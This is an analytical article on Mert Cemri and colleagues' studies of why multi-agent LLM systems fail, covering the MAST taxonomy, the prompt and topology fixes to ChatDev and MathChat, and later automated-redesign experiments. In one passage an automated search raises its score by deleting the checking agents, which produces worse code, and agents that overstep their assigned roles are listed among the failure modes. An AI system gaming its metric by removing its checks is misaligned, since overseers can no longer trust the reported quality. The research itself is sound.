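# Mert Cemri's intervention studies: how far better prompts and topologies fix multi-agent AI systems

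## The question, the two agent systems and the list of failures

A multi-agent system is a group of language-model agents that work on one task by exchanging messages, each under its own written instructions. Developers build such systems hoping that dividing the work will help, with one agent planning, another writing code and another looking for mistakes. The gains over a single agent have often been small, and failures have been common. ChatDev, a well-known system whose agents play the staff of a software company, produced a correct program for only a third of 30 fairly simple tasks.

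Mert Cemri, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is the first-named author of the best-known study of these failures, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The team read the records of failed runs and sorted the failures into a list. They then tested whether clearer instructions and a better arrangement of the agents would fix the failures in ChatDev and in MathChat, a system for solving maths problems. These changes helped only partly, and the team concluded that multi-agent systems need a deeper redesign.

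The answer matters to anyone deciding how to improve these systems. If a failure disappears when someone rewrites a paragraph of instructions, the instructions caused it and the fix is easy. If the failure persists, the cause may be the language model itself, the way the agents pass information along, or the lack of any real check on the result. Better prompts would probably do little about those problems.

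Cemri shares first authorship equally with Melissa Pan and Shuyi Yang. The work came out in stages, and some of its numbers differ between versions. The workshop paper *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?* (Pan, Cemri and colleagues, 2025) studied five systems and listed 18 types of failure. It already included the two kinds of remedy, to test whether developers could easily have avoided the failures. The first version of the full paper followed in March 2025 and cut the list to 14. A second version widened the study to seven systems and gave the list its present name, MAST. The final version appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Cemri has since moved towards automated search, as first author of *AdaEvolve* (2026), a method in which a language model repeatedly proposes new programs and the search adjusts based on the size of recent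 improvements.

### Agents, prompts and topologies

Cemri and colleagues define an agent by three components: a prompt, which sets its initial state; the conversation so far, which is its current state; and the ability to act on its surroundings, for instance by running code. The prompt is the text the model receives before work begins. In a multi-agent system, it usually contains a role specification, which states the agent's job and authority ("you are the reviewer; check the code for errors"). The agents often run on the same base model, so only their prompts distinguish the "programmer" from the "reviewer".

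A system's topology covers which agents exist, who sends messages to whom, in what order, and who may end the run. For example, a writer and a reviewer can work in a line, where the reviewer comments once and the run ends, or in a loop, where the text goes back to the writer until the reviewer approves it.

One reason to test prompts and topology separately is that a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt, while the surrounding program can enforce a rule regardless of what the model does. For example, agents may still try to end a discussion when their prompts include the sentence "only the chief executive may close the discussion", but they can't end it if the program ignores closing messages from everyone except the chief executive.

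A trace is the full record of the agents' messages and actions in one run. The traces the Berkeley group studied averaged more than 15,000 lines of text, so even an expert needs a long time to find where a run went wrong.

### One run of ChatDev

If a user asks ChatDev for a two-player chess game that runs in a terminal, the system divides the work into design, coding and testing, and splits each phase into smaller subtasks. *ChatDev* (2023), the system's own paper, calls this sequence of subtasks a chat chain. Each link is a conversation between agents in particular roles, and its outcome becomes the input of the next.

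In the design phase, agents acting as executives, such as the chief executive officer and the chief technology officer, exchange messages until they have settled what the program should do and how to build it. A programmer agent then writes the code, a reviewer sends back comments, and the programmer revises. Finally, a tester tries the program and reports errors for the programmer to fix. *Think-on-Process* (2024), a study that builds on ChatDev, lists seven roles (the other two are a chief product officer and a designer). It describes the testers as compiling the finished software in a runtime environment that ChatDev supplies.

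Two features of this design matter for the later experiments. First, the phases run in a fixed order, so once coding has begun, the agents have no regular way to send a serious design mistake back to the executives. Second, the final test is weaker than it sounds, because a chess program can compile and start without trouble and still let a rook move diagonally.

ChatDev's designers foresaw some communication problems and had agents ask for more specific details before answering, which should reduce the number of invented functions and missing files. The baseline in the case study therefore already included review, testing and a rule for clarification.

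### One run of MathChat

MathChat, the smaller system, comes with AG2, an open-source toolkit for building conversations between agents, formerly named AutoGen. Cemri and colleagues describe it as a student agent that works with an assistant able to run Python code. In the original design, which Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) set out in *MathChat*, the assistant is a language model that writes the code, but a "user proxy" standing in for the human user runs it.

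A run in that original design goes as follows.

1. The user proxy sends the assistant the problem together with a prompt. The prompt offers three strategies (write one program that solves the whole problem, reason without code, or go step by step with code where it helps) and asks for the final answer inside a box, a standard piece of mathematical notation.
2. The assistant replies with reasoning, code or both.
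3. The user proxy extracts any code, runs it, and returns the result or the error message. If it finds no code and no boxed answer, it tells the assistant to continue. After three errors in a row it asks the assistant to work the step out without code.
4. The run ends when the user proxy detects a boxed answer, or when the conversation reaches its limit, which Wu and colleagues set at 15 messages.

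The user proxy detects the end of the conversation by matching a pattern in the text, and it cannot judge whether the boxed answer is right. Because much of its behaviour also follows fixed rules, one language model does nearly all the reasoning, which makes the original MathChat a borderline case of a multi-agent system.

Wu and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on 300 hard competition problems with three versions of the opening prompt. It solved 134 with the full version, 118 with a simplified one that kept only the step-by-step strategy, and 127 when that simplified prompt also included a calculation tool. The choice of prompt thus made a difference of up to 16 problems, or about five percentage points, which is a useful point of comparison for the gains that later came from rewriting MathChat's prompt.

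### MAST, the list of failures

Saying which failures a fix has repaired requires a name for each one. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST, called MASFT in the first version) contains 14 failure modes in three categories.

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| 1. System design issues | 1.1 disobey task specification; 1.2 disobey role specification; 1.3 step repetition; 1.4 loss of conversation history; 1.5 unaware of termination conditions |
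| 2. Inter-agent misalignment | 2.1 conversation reset; 2.2 fail to ask for clarification; 2.3 task derailment; 2.4 information withholding; 2.5 ignored other agent's input; 2.6 reasoning–action mismatch |
| 3. Task verification | 3.1 premature termination; 3.2 no or incomplete verification; 3.3 incorrect verification |

Five of these matter most for the case studies.

Mode 1.2, disobeying the role specification, occurs when an agent steps outside its assigned job. In some ChatDev runs, the chief product officer agent took over the chief executive's role, defining the product and making the final decisions alone.

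In Mode 1.5, no agent recognises that the conditions for stopping hold, so the run continues when it should stop. Cemri and colleagues give the example of a maths problem that lacks a number needed for the solution. The agents keep talking, although further conversation cannot supply the number.

Mode 3.1, premature termination, is the opposite error, in which the run ends before the agents have exchanged what they need or reached the goal. In a later article co-written with Cemri, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied the list to agents that diagnose faults in computer infrastructure. They found that runs on the model Kimi-K2 often ended just short of a solution.

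Modes 3.2 and 3.3 both concern checking. In 3.2 the check is missing or incomplete, as when ChatDev's reviewers pass a chess program because the code compiles, without testing it against the rules of chess. Mode 3.3 covers checks that reach the wrong verdict, as when one agent miscalculates and another reviews the calculation and approves it. The modes can be hard to tell apart in practice. Sebin and colleagues describe runs on Gemini-3-Flash in which the system found the right signals but stopped before comparing them with the evidence. They count this as incorrect verification, though it could arguably be 3.1 or 3.2.

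A run can also show a failure mode and still complete its task. In the same article, step repetition appeared in more than 90% of the successful Kimi-K2 runs, since an engineer watching a service recover has good reason to query the same measurement several times. A remedy could therefore lower the count of failure modes without increasing the number of tasks solved, or the reverse.

### How reliable the labels are

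The Berkeley group built the list from the bottom up. Expert annotators read 150 traces and wrote down what went wrong without a fixed scheme, then grouped their observations, labelled traces independently with the resulting draft, argued over the disagreements and rewrote the definitions. At the end of this process the annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance alone would produce: 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In symbols,

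κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance. A value of 0.88 is high. It describes people who had worked out the definitions together, though, and an outsider with only the written list might well do worse.

The collection holds more than 1,600 traces, according to the final abstract of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. That was too many to label entirely by hand, so Cemri and colleagues used an LLM annotator for the rest. They gave o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, each trace with the definitions of the failure modes and some worked examples, and had it mark which modes occurred. They report an accuracy of 94% and a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

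The two figures look far apart because the formula corrects for chance agreement, which they imply is about 74%. Most modes are absent from most traces, so an annotator that answered "absent" nearly every time would agree with the humans most of the time. The annotator's recall of 0.77 and precision of 0.83 are more informative. It missed nearly a quarter of the failures that humans marked, and about one in six of its marks was a false alarm. That seems good enough to show a large shift in a common failure mode, but for a mode that appears in only a handful of traces, a change of one or two traces could be the annotator's error.

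In the second version of the paper, design issues made up about 42% of the failures found, misalignment between agents 37% and verification problems 21%. No category dominates, so a single kind of repair would probably not be enough.

### The test problems

The case studies used three sets of tasks. For ChatDev, the authors wrote ProgramDev-v0, a set of 32 requests for small programs that range from a body-mass-index calculator to the chess game described above. Each program counts for about three percentage points of the success rate. (ProgramDev, the source of the one-third success rate, is a different set of 30 tasks.) The authors also tested ChatDev on HumanEval, OpenAI's collection of 164 short Python problems. Each problem describes one function, and automatic tests check whether the code works. HumanEval is larger and easier to score than ProgramDev-v0, but a single function leaves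 little work to divide among a team of executives, programmers and testers.

MathChat worked on 200 problems drawn at random from GSM-Plus. This benchmark takes school-level word problems from an older collection, GSM8K, and makes eight variants of each, for instance by changing the numbers, adding irrelevant details or reversing the question. One variant removes information needed for the solution, so the correct response is to say that the problem has no answer. If the sample matched the benchmark's proportions, about 25 of the 200 problems were of this kind. MathChat stops only at a boxed answer or at the message limit, which puts some pressure on the model to box a number even when the problem has no answer.

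The agents in these experiments ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024. Both models are now several generations old, so the success rates are a poor guide to what the same systems would achieve today. The failure modes remain more relevant. Sebin and colleagues examined 310 traces from three newer models and found an average of 2.6 failure modes per failed run for Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Modes 1.5, 3.1 and 3.3 were still prominent. They call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, although the same article elsewhere lists it among the failure modes from which a run can recover. Their traces came from an agent that used tools to investigate faults, not from a simulated company like ChatDev, so problems with stopping and checking apparently occur even without a team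 of agents.

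## What was changed in AG2 and ChatDev, and how much it helped

Cemri and colleagues tested three versions of each system: the original, one with rewritten prompts, and one with a new topology. They kept the base model and tasks the same within each comparison. The MathChat results are more reliable because they ran every version six times on 200 problems with GPT-4, and again with GPT-4o. The ChatDev gains look larger but come from far fewer tasks.

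### MathChat: a stricter prompt and a team of three

MathChat's original prompt has little about checking results. Its step-by-step strategy includes an instruction to "Continue if you think the result is correct" and otherwise to correct the code or reasoning. The strategies for solving a problem with a single program, or without code, include no such instruction.

The rewritten prompt puts the instructions under clear headings and adds a verification section that tells the assistant to check its result before giving a final answer. It also adds a rule that the assistant should answer "None" when a problem lacks necessary data.

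For the new topology, Cemri and colleagues replaced the original two agents with three. A Problem Solver reasons through the problem in words, without tools. A Coder writes and runs Python code to solve it. A Verifier reads the discussion and either confirms the answer or sends the other two back to argue further, and only the Verifier can end the run. Since the Solver and the Coder use different methods, an arithmetic mistake by one of them should show up as a disagreement. If both misread the question in the same way, the Verifier has to notice the mistake from the text alone.

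The table gives the average accuracy over the six runs, in per cent, with the spread between runs.

| Version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.75 ± 1.94 | 84.25 ± 1.86 |
| New prompt | 89.75 ± 1.44 | 89.00 ± 1.38 |
| New topology | 85.50 ± 1.18 | 88.83 ± 1.51 |

Each problem counts for half a percentage point, so the system solved about ten more problems per run with the new prompt than in the baseline. The error rate fell by roughly a third, from 15.25% to 10.25% with GPT-4 and from 15.75% to 11% with GPT-4o.

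The three-agent team never beat the new prompt. With GPT-4o the two were a third of a problem apart, a negligible difference, and with GPT-4 the team was more than four points behind. Three agents also tend to cost more to run than two. On these figures, a developer who could make only one of the changes would do better to rewrite the prompt.

### What the p-values cover

Cemri and colleagues tested whether the differences could be noise. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change had no real effect. They report a p-value of 0.4 for the new topology with GPT-4, which gives no reason to believe it helped, and 0.03 for both changes with GPT-4o.

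The repeated p-value of 0.03 probably reflects a limit of the test. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice for small samples, pairs each baseline run with a run of the changed system and measures how consistently the differences point one way. Six pairs allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of gains and losses, all equally likely if the change has no effect. The two most extreme are six gains and six losses, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. If the study used this test, all six GPT-4o runs beat their paired baseline runs under both changes, and even a much larger gain would have produced the same p-value. A rank-sum test, which compares the two groups of six without pairing them, can go as low as 0.002. With averages this far apart, it would probably have given a p-value well below 0.03.

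These tests cover only the randomness between runs. All six runs used the same 200 problems, so they can't show how well the gain would carry over to other problems. The evidence for that depends on how many problems the system solved only with the new prompt, and how many it solved only with the old one. If those numbers were ten and zero, a paired test across problems would give p = 0.002, which is strong evidence. If they were 16 and six, the net gain would still be ten, but the p-value would rise to about 0.05. Cemri and colleagues publish only the averages, which fit both cases.

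### The rule about missing data

The improvement is probably real, at least on these problems. Part of it could come from the "None" rule rather than from better checking, because GSM-Plus contains many problems that have no answer.

*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the example of a question in which Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a table-tennis session and 25% more in the second half. The altered question says only that he scores "more points" in the second half, so nobody can work out the total. GPT-4 recognised this, but ToRA-13B, a smaller model trained for mathematics, wrote a program that doubled the first score without any basis to get the second, and printed a total of 12.

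This kind of error is a particular risk for a system like MathChat. A program can't run without a value for every quantity, so a model that answers in code must either invent the missing number or stop writing code. The original prompt steers the assistant towards Python and doesn't mention that a problem may have no answer.

GPT-4 correctly answered 67.5% of the questions with missing data and between 79.5% and 93.9% of each of the other seven types, according to the benchmark's project page, *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Evaluating the Robustness of LLMs*. Li and colleagues found that leaving out the missing-data questions would raise its overall score from 85.58% to 88.16%. The 85.58% score is close to MathChat's baseline of 84.75%, although GPT-4 was answering alone and in words. The breakdown may therefore be a fair guide to which types of question MathChat's baseline got wrong, though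 the samples differ and the GPT-4 versions may too.

If about 25 of the 200 problems had missing data and MathChat's baseline handled 67.5% of them correctly, it got about 17 right and eight wrong. The "None" rule could therefore explain up to eight of the roughly ten problems the new prompt gained, if it fixed all eight errors and never led the assistant to give up on a solvable problem.

A perfect rule is unlikely, and another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests a more modest effect. They designed a prompting method called Comp, which tells the model to list the facts in a question, set a small goal, calculate, and check whether it has reached the answer. If no valid answer exists, the model is told to finish with "So the answer is None". They compared Comp with ordinary step-by-step prompting, using GPT-3.5-Turbo on 120 original questions and their variants.

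| Method (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | All variants | Missing data only |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 62.92% | 40.83% |
| Step-by-step prompting, majority vote of five answers | 66.88% | 40.00% |
| Comp | 65.52% | 54.17% |

Missing-data questions made up an eighth of the variants but contributed nearly two thirds of Comp's overall gain. Majority voting raised the total score by more than Comp did but left the missing-data score unchanged. More attempts at the same prompt evidently don't get a model to decline a question, while a method that explicitly permits declining did help. Comp also changed several other things, so the improvement can't all be credited to that permission. If the 13-point improvement carried over to MathChat, it would mean three or four more problems solved out of 25, or about a third of the gain from the new prompt.

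One result is evidence against attributing too much of the gain to the rule. The Verifier's prompt in the three-agent team contains the same instruction to answer "None", yet with GPT-4 the team solved only one or two more problems than the baseline. If the rule reliably added eight solved problems, the team must have lost most of them elsewhere. The result is equally strong evidence against attributing the gain to verification, since this team had an agent whose whole job was to verify.

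Scoring could also have affected the comparison. On missing-data questions, Li and colleagues accepted about twenty phrasings as correct, including "cannot determine" and "does not specify". A stricter scorer that accepted only "None" would have marked some correct baseline answers as wrong, and the new prompt would have gained points just by standardising the wording. But this can't have happened on every missing-data question. A baseline that scored zero on 25 such problems would have needed about 97% on the rest to reach 84.75% overall, far above the 88% that GPT-4 achieved on those other question types for Li and colleagues.

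Cemri and colleagues give one accuracy figure for each version and model, with no breakdown by type of problem. Comparing the versions on only the answerable problems would show how much of the gain remains without the missing-data questions. Adding only the "None" rule to the original prompt would be a more direct test and would take little work.

### ChatDev: firmer roles and a loop

Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev in response to failures in the traces, such as the chief product officer agent making decisions that belonged to the chief executive. They rewrote the role specifications so that only the superior agent in a conversation may end it. They also told the agents that check the program to look for edge cases specific to the task. For a chess game, these might include castling or a move that exposes the player's own king. Both changes are prompt instructions, so they work only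 as far as the agents follow them.

The new topology turned ChatDev's one-way sequence into a loop. The original run ends after testing, whatever state the program is in. In the loop, the work goes back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirms that the program satisfies all the reviews. A cap on the number of rounds prevents the loop from running forever.

This is a stricter condition for stopping, but it depends on what the reviewers ask for. If no reviewer mentions that the rook can move diagonally, the chief technology officer can truthfully confirm that the programmer has dealt with every comment, and the user still gets a broken chess game. The chief technology officer is also a language model, with the same weaknesses as the other agents.

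Cemri and colleagues report success rates as percentages. The task counts in the table are calculated from those percentages and the number of tasks in each set.

| Version | ProgramDev-v0 (32 tasks) | HumanEval (164 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.0% (8 tasks) | 89.6% (147 problems) |
| Rewritten roles | 34.4% (11 tasks) | 90.3% (about 148 problems) |
| Loop | 40.6% (13 tasks) | 91.5% (150 problems) |

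The 90.3% figure does not match any whole number of problems, since 148 out of 164 rounds to 90.2%. It may be a rounding error or an average of several runs, but the paper reports no repeated runs for ChatDev.

If the loop broke none of the tasks that the baseline had solved, it repaired five of the baseline's 24 failures on ProgramDev-v0 and left 19. Even in this best case, five tasks are too few to rule out luck, since an exact paired test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the loop fixed six tasks and broke one, the p-value doubles to 0.125. The rewritten roles solved only three more tasks than the baseline, so their p-value can't be below 0.25.

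Repeated runs would have made the ChatDev results much easier to interpret. MathChat's accuracy varied by one or two points between runs of the same version, or two to four problems out of 200. A ChatDev run involves many more steps, and an early design decision can determine whether the final program works, so the same request might well succeed in one run and fail in another. Without a second run of the unchanged baseline, it is unclear whether it would have solved eight tasks again or a different number, such as six or ten.

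Both changes raised the HumanEval score too, which adds a little support. The gains were about one problem for the rewritten roles and three for the loop, which is also within the range of chance.

The loop raised ChatDev's score by 15.6 points on ProgramDev-v0 but only 1.9 on HumanEval, where the baseline had just 17 failures left to repair. It removed a similar share of the failures on both, 21% on ProgramDev-v0 and 18% on HumanEval. The new MathChat prompt removed a larger share, about a third, although it raised the score by only five points.

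### What produced the ChatDev gains

Cemri and colleagues attribute the 9.4-point gain from the rewritten roles to the rule that gives the chief executive the final say. Their experiment can't isolate that rule's effect, because the same version also gave the checking agents new instructions. Either change, or chance, could have produced the three extra successes. Separating these explanations would require testing a version with only the chief executive rule, on many more than 32 tasks.

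They also describe the change behind the 15.6-point gain in two ways, in one place as an added verification step and in another as a move from a one-way workflow to a loop. Both descriptions fit, since the loop ends with a check by the chief technology officer, but they could lead a developer to make different repairs. Someone who reads only about a verification step might add a final check without adding the loop, and that check could detect a faulty program but not send it back for repair.

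The loop also gives the agents more attempts, and therefore more calls to the base model, than the baseline had. Running the original ChatDev several times and keeping the best program might have produced some of the five extra successes, if there was a way to tell which program was best. The loop's contribution also depends on whether the looped version kept the rewritten roles. If it did, the loop added two successes to the three gained from the roles.

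The first version of the paper gives ChatDev's improvement as 14% in the text but 15.6 points in the results table. The table is more likely to be right, since five of the 32 tasks is 15.6%, while 14% would be about four and a half tasks.

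## The case that multi-agent systems need structural redesign

From these partial gains, Cemri and colleagues draw a conclusion about multi-agent systems in general. Their argument has three steps.

1. The model and the tasks stayed the same, yet changing the prompts or the topology raised the success rate. At least some failures therefore come from the design of the system.
2. The changes left most failures in place. Even with the loop, ChatDev failed 19 of its 32 programming tasks.
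3. Removing the rest will therefore take deeper changes to how the agents work together.

Step 1 requires only one real improvement, and MathChat's new prompt probably provides one, even if the ChatDev gains were due to chance. Step 2 is clearly true of both systems.

Vague requests from users might explain some of the failures, but Cemri and colleagues report that giving ChatDev a clearer request for Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a five-letter word, did not fix the result. In one trace of a Wordle-like game, the programmer agent never updated its first draft, which contained only five words, during seven rounds of discussion with other roles, and more discussion can't help if no agent acts on it. The example rules out vagueness as the whole explanation, but a weak model could ignore a clear request just as a badly organised team could.

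Cemri and colleagues also draw on research into human organisations. They cite Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in nuclear power and other hazardous industries, to argue that capable people can fail catastrophically in a badly structured organisation. They also discuss high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Karlene Roberts and Denise Rousseau listed eight characteristics of these organisations in 1989, and some MAST failure modes look like violations of them. For example, an agent that oversteps its role violates the strict hierarchy, and one that doesn't ask for clarification fails to defer to expertise.

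The analogy is suggestive, but Perrow's work doesn't clearly favour redesign. He thought some accidents were unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on each other, and that extra safety devices could make the problem worse. On that view, the remedy for an unreliable team of agents might be fewer agents. Human colleagues also bring different knowledge, while agents on the same base model probably share many blind spots, so adding a second agent as a reviewer may help less than adding a second human reviewer in a company.

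### Tactical approaches and structural strategies

Cemri and colleagues divide the possible remedies into tactical approaches and structural strategies. Tactical approaches are targeted changes to prompts, topology or conversation rules, such as a clearer role, an instruction to double-check, or a majority vote over several attempts. The five structural strategies they describe affect the whole system.

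- Thorough verification relies on evidence from outside the conversation instead of an agent's opinion. For code, this means tests that exercise the program. For factual questions, it means checks against trusted data, and for reasoning, a formal check of the steps. Each field needs its own method, and even experts struggle to cover every edge case of a program.
- A standard communication protocol replaces free text with messages that state their purpose and contents in a fixed form, so that software can reject an incomplete one.
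- Confidence measures let an agent act only when its estimated chance of being right exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, it stops to gather more information.
- Memory and state management keeps a structured record of the work outside the conversation. An agent can then look up a requirement that has dropped out of the text it can see.
- Reinforcement learning trains the agents for their roles by rewarding actions that advance the task and penalising wasted ones.

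In one trace, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent had read documentation requiring a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and never passed on the correct format. A protocol with a required message field for the login format could have exposed the mismatch before the first attempt.

Reinforcement learning fits the argument less well than the other four, because it changes the model and leaves the organisation of the agents alone.

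The boundary between tactical and structural fixes is also hard to draw. Cemri and colleagues call the ChatDev loop a "fundamental change" to the topology, yet they class topology changes as tactical. They also list redesigning the topology for verification as tactical, but comprehensive verification as structural. The ChatDev loop ends only after a check, so it has features of both.

### Failure counts after the changes

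Success rates don't show which failure modes a change removed, so Cemri and colleagues also ran the LLM annotator on traces from each version. They report that the new prompts and the new topologies each reduced failures in both systems, and that the topologies worked better. The table gives sums of the bar labels in their charts, with the bars read in the order of the legend.

| Version | ChatDev | MathChat |
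|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,080 | 1,622 |
| New prompts | 951 | 1,818 |
| New topology | 900 | 462 |

ChatDev's total failures fell by 12% with the rewritten roles and by 17% with the loop, as the paper's text suggests. MathChat's total rose by 12% with the new prompt, and 12 of the 14 failure modes became more common. Someone may have swapped the baseline and new-prompt labels when drawing the chart, in which case the text is right. Otherwise, the annotator found more failures in MathChat's traces even though the prompt improved its accuracy.

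A swap would not explain the three-agent team's results. Its total is more than 70% below both of the others, yet the team was no more accurate than the version with the new prompt.

Cemri and colleagues do not give the number of traces behind each bar, so the totals may not be comparable. If the annotator marks each mode at most once per trace, the new-prompt version's highest count requires at least 168 traces, while the three-agent team's requires only 50. A smaller sample could explain some or all of the drop.

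The ChatDev counts are also suspiciously similar. In the baseline, 12 of the 14 failure modes had counts between 80 and 88, and the exceptions were ignored input (29) and missing or incomplete verification (40). Agents are unlikely to have lost the conversation history, overstepped their roles and stopped too early almost equally often. More likely, the annotator barely told these modes apart and marked most of the list whenever a trace looked bad. In a separate comparison, the same annotator found only 264 failures in 100 ChatDev traces, and the counts varied widely between categories.

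Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give further reason for caution in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*. They had GPT-5.4, a much newer model than o1, label 851 of the Berkeley traces with the MAST judging procedure. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.363. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 averages it over the failure modes, so rare modes count as much as common ones. In the original study, o1 reached an F1 of 0.80 against human experts, but GPT-5.4 was scored against the labels released with the traces, most of which presumably came from o1. Its score therefore shows that two models disagree a great deal, but not which is right.

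Even perfect counts of failure modes would only weakly predict whether a run succeeds. In a small sample from ChatDev and MetaGPT, which both simulate software companies, Cemri and colleagues found an average of 1.0 failure modes in successful ChatDev runs and 1.35 in failed ones. Incorrect verification appeared in 20% of the successes and 25% of the failures.

Cemri and colleagues single out two failure modes, being unaware of the termination conditions and withholding information, as especially harmful because they appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. This rests on very few cases. The published percentages fit a sample of 22 successful and 38 failed runs, with the termination problem in four of the failures and withheld information in two. If the termination problem were unrelated to failure, all four cases would still fall among the failed runs about 15% of the time.

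### Whether the conclusion follows

The failure counts add little support to the argument, and the fact that the prompt and topology changes fell short does not show that deeper changes are needed. Cemri and colleagues did not test any strategy that they class as structural. Their case studies show that one team's patches left many failures in place, but provide no evidence that a message protocol or better memory would have repaired any of them. The remaining failures might come from the base model, or better prompts than the ones the team tried might fix them.

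Counting the loop as structural doesn't rescue the argument, since it solved only two more tasks than the rewritten roles.

Cemri and colleagues offer a better reply by comparing two complete systems. They ran ChatDev and MetaGPT, both with GPT-4o, on the same 100 programming tasks and had the annotator count the failures.

| Failure category | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 118 | 38 |
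| Inter-agent misalignment | 116 | 47 |
| Task verification | 30 | 77 |

These differences are far larger than those the ChatDev patches produced, and the systems' designs plausibly explain them. MetaGPT works like an assembly line and gives each role a standard operating procedure, which should help agents follow their instructions. ChatDev devotes whole phases to review and testing, which should reduce verification failures. If organisation matters this much when the model stays the same, a thorough redesign could achieve more than a patch.

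The comparison is good evidence that the choice of system affects which failures occur, but weaker evidence that redesign would fix them. ChatDev and MetaGPT differ in many ways at once, and MetaGPT's procedures are written into the agents' prompts, so some of its advantage may come from a remedy that Cemri and colleagues would call tactical. MetaGPT had 39% fewer failures in total than ChatDev, but this may not mean many more working programs. On the smaller ProgramDev set of 30 tasks, MetaGPT solved 12 and ChatDev solved 10.

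Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. In the 851 Berkeley traces, the type of failure varied with the topology. Systems that pass work forward from stage to stage tended to lose information, while systems with a central coordinator had more trouble with verification. Each framework in those traces has its own topology, so the differences could have come from other features of the frameworks. To check this, Liu and colleagues produced 408 more traces within a single framework, 102 for each of four topologies, and saw broadly similar patterns. But their results concern the mix of failures, which a new topology could change without raising the success rate.

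Cemri and colleagues have moderated their claim. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that the failures pointed to "fundamental design flaws" in multi-agent systems, and conjectured that better base models alone would not remove them all. In the final version, they wrote "design challenges" instead. They still call for redesign, but they now expect that improvements will probably have to address both the organisation of the agents and the underlying model. The revised position fits the evidence better, but it gives developers less guidance about which of the two to change first.

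### Later tests of redesign

Cemri's later work comes closer to testing the structural strategies. *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, a December 2025 paper by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, describes an attempt to automate the redesign using OpenEvolve, a tool that has a language model propose edits to a program, runs each new version and keeps the better ones. The program was a MetaGPT-style team in which a coder, a tester and a reviewer worked in sequence on six programming tasks.

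The search tried to maximise the score

score = 1 / (1 + n),

where n is the number of failures that the MAST annotator found. Over 46 rounds the score rose from 0.136, which corresponds to just over six failures per task, to 0.50, which corresponds to one.

Cemri and colleagues credit structured verification and explicit communication for the biggest gains, and play down "clever prompt tweaks". Yet they also describe a prompt change as the most effective edit. It told the coder to produce only code, without planning or explaining, and the reviewer to write only brief comments. The search later added a separate verifier and addressed each message to a named agent.

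The new verifier checks only that the code and the tests are valid Python, that the tests contain a test function or an assertion, and that the tests mention at least one function from the code. These checks don't determine whether the program does what the user asked for.

Cemri and colleagues do not report how many of the six tasks the improved team solved, and their second experiment shows that a higher score does not guarantee better code. When they let the search change the number of agents, it removed the tester and the reviewer and left two coders. The score again reached about 0.5, because a team without a checking agent commits fewer checking errors, but the code was worse. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which Cemri co-wrote, treats this result as a reason to restrict which parts of a system such a search may change.

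*Automating Algorithm Discovery* (Part 2), a February 2026 follow-up by Kadakia, Cemri and colleagues, did measure success on new problems. It started with a chain of three agents for olympiad mathematics: a translator that restated the problem, a reasoner and a verifier. The team ran two searches of 50 rounds on 20 problems. One search received only a right-or-wrong result for each answer, while the other also received a MAST diagnosis of what had gone wrong. This time, neither search could delete the verifier.

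The search with right-or-wrong feedback mostly added mathematical hints to the reasoner's prompt, while the search with MAST feedback built a chain of seven agents. One of these agents rewrites the problem as a single line in a standard format, and another ignores the earlier arithmetic and recomputes the answer. These additions are simple forms of a communication protocol and thorough verification, so the experiment comes close to comparing structural changes with a better prompt.

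On 100 new problems, the seven-agent system solved 33 and the system with the hints solved 25. That is encouraging, but the difference could be due to chance. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.2. Kadakia and colleagues describe only one search with each kind of feedback, and another pair of searches might have produced quite different systems. The redesigned system also failed two thirds of the problems.

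By July 2026 Cemri had moved away from a fixed list of failures. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdaMAST, which derives a new list from each system's own traces. It sorts failures by whether the remedy belongs in the software around the agents, in one agent's role, or in the agents' knowledge of the task. The last category narrows the case for redesign. An agent that chooses the wrong kind of algorithm for a programming problem, for example, may just need to know more about algorithms, and rearranging the team would not provide that knowledge.

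One AdaMAST experiment also shows how much a tactical change can still achieve. Cemri and colleagues gave the list of failures to SWE-agent, a single agent that repairs software, and had it check its work against the list at set points. It resolved 70% of the tasks in a small benchmark, compared with 60% when it wrote free-form criticism of its work. With the original MAST list, it resolved 68%. The gain of up to ten points came from giving one agent extra text and instructions, and didn't involve redesigning a team.

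*EMAS* (2026) compares structure and prompt text more directly. A language model wrote a standard operating procedure for a type of task. One version of the system received the procedure in a single prompt. In the other, the model broke the same procedure down into an executable multi-agent system. The multi-agent version had the higher overall accuracy on four benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming, planning and combinatorial search, with both base models tested, Qwen3.6-27B and Kimi-K2-6. Since both versions had the same procedure, the wording of the instructions is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the multi-agent version may have made more calls to the model, and extra calls could explain its higher accuracy, as they could the gain from ChatDev's loop.

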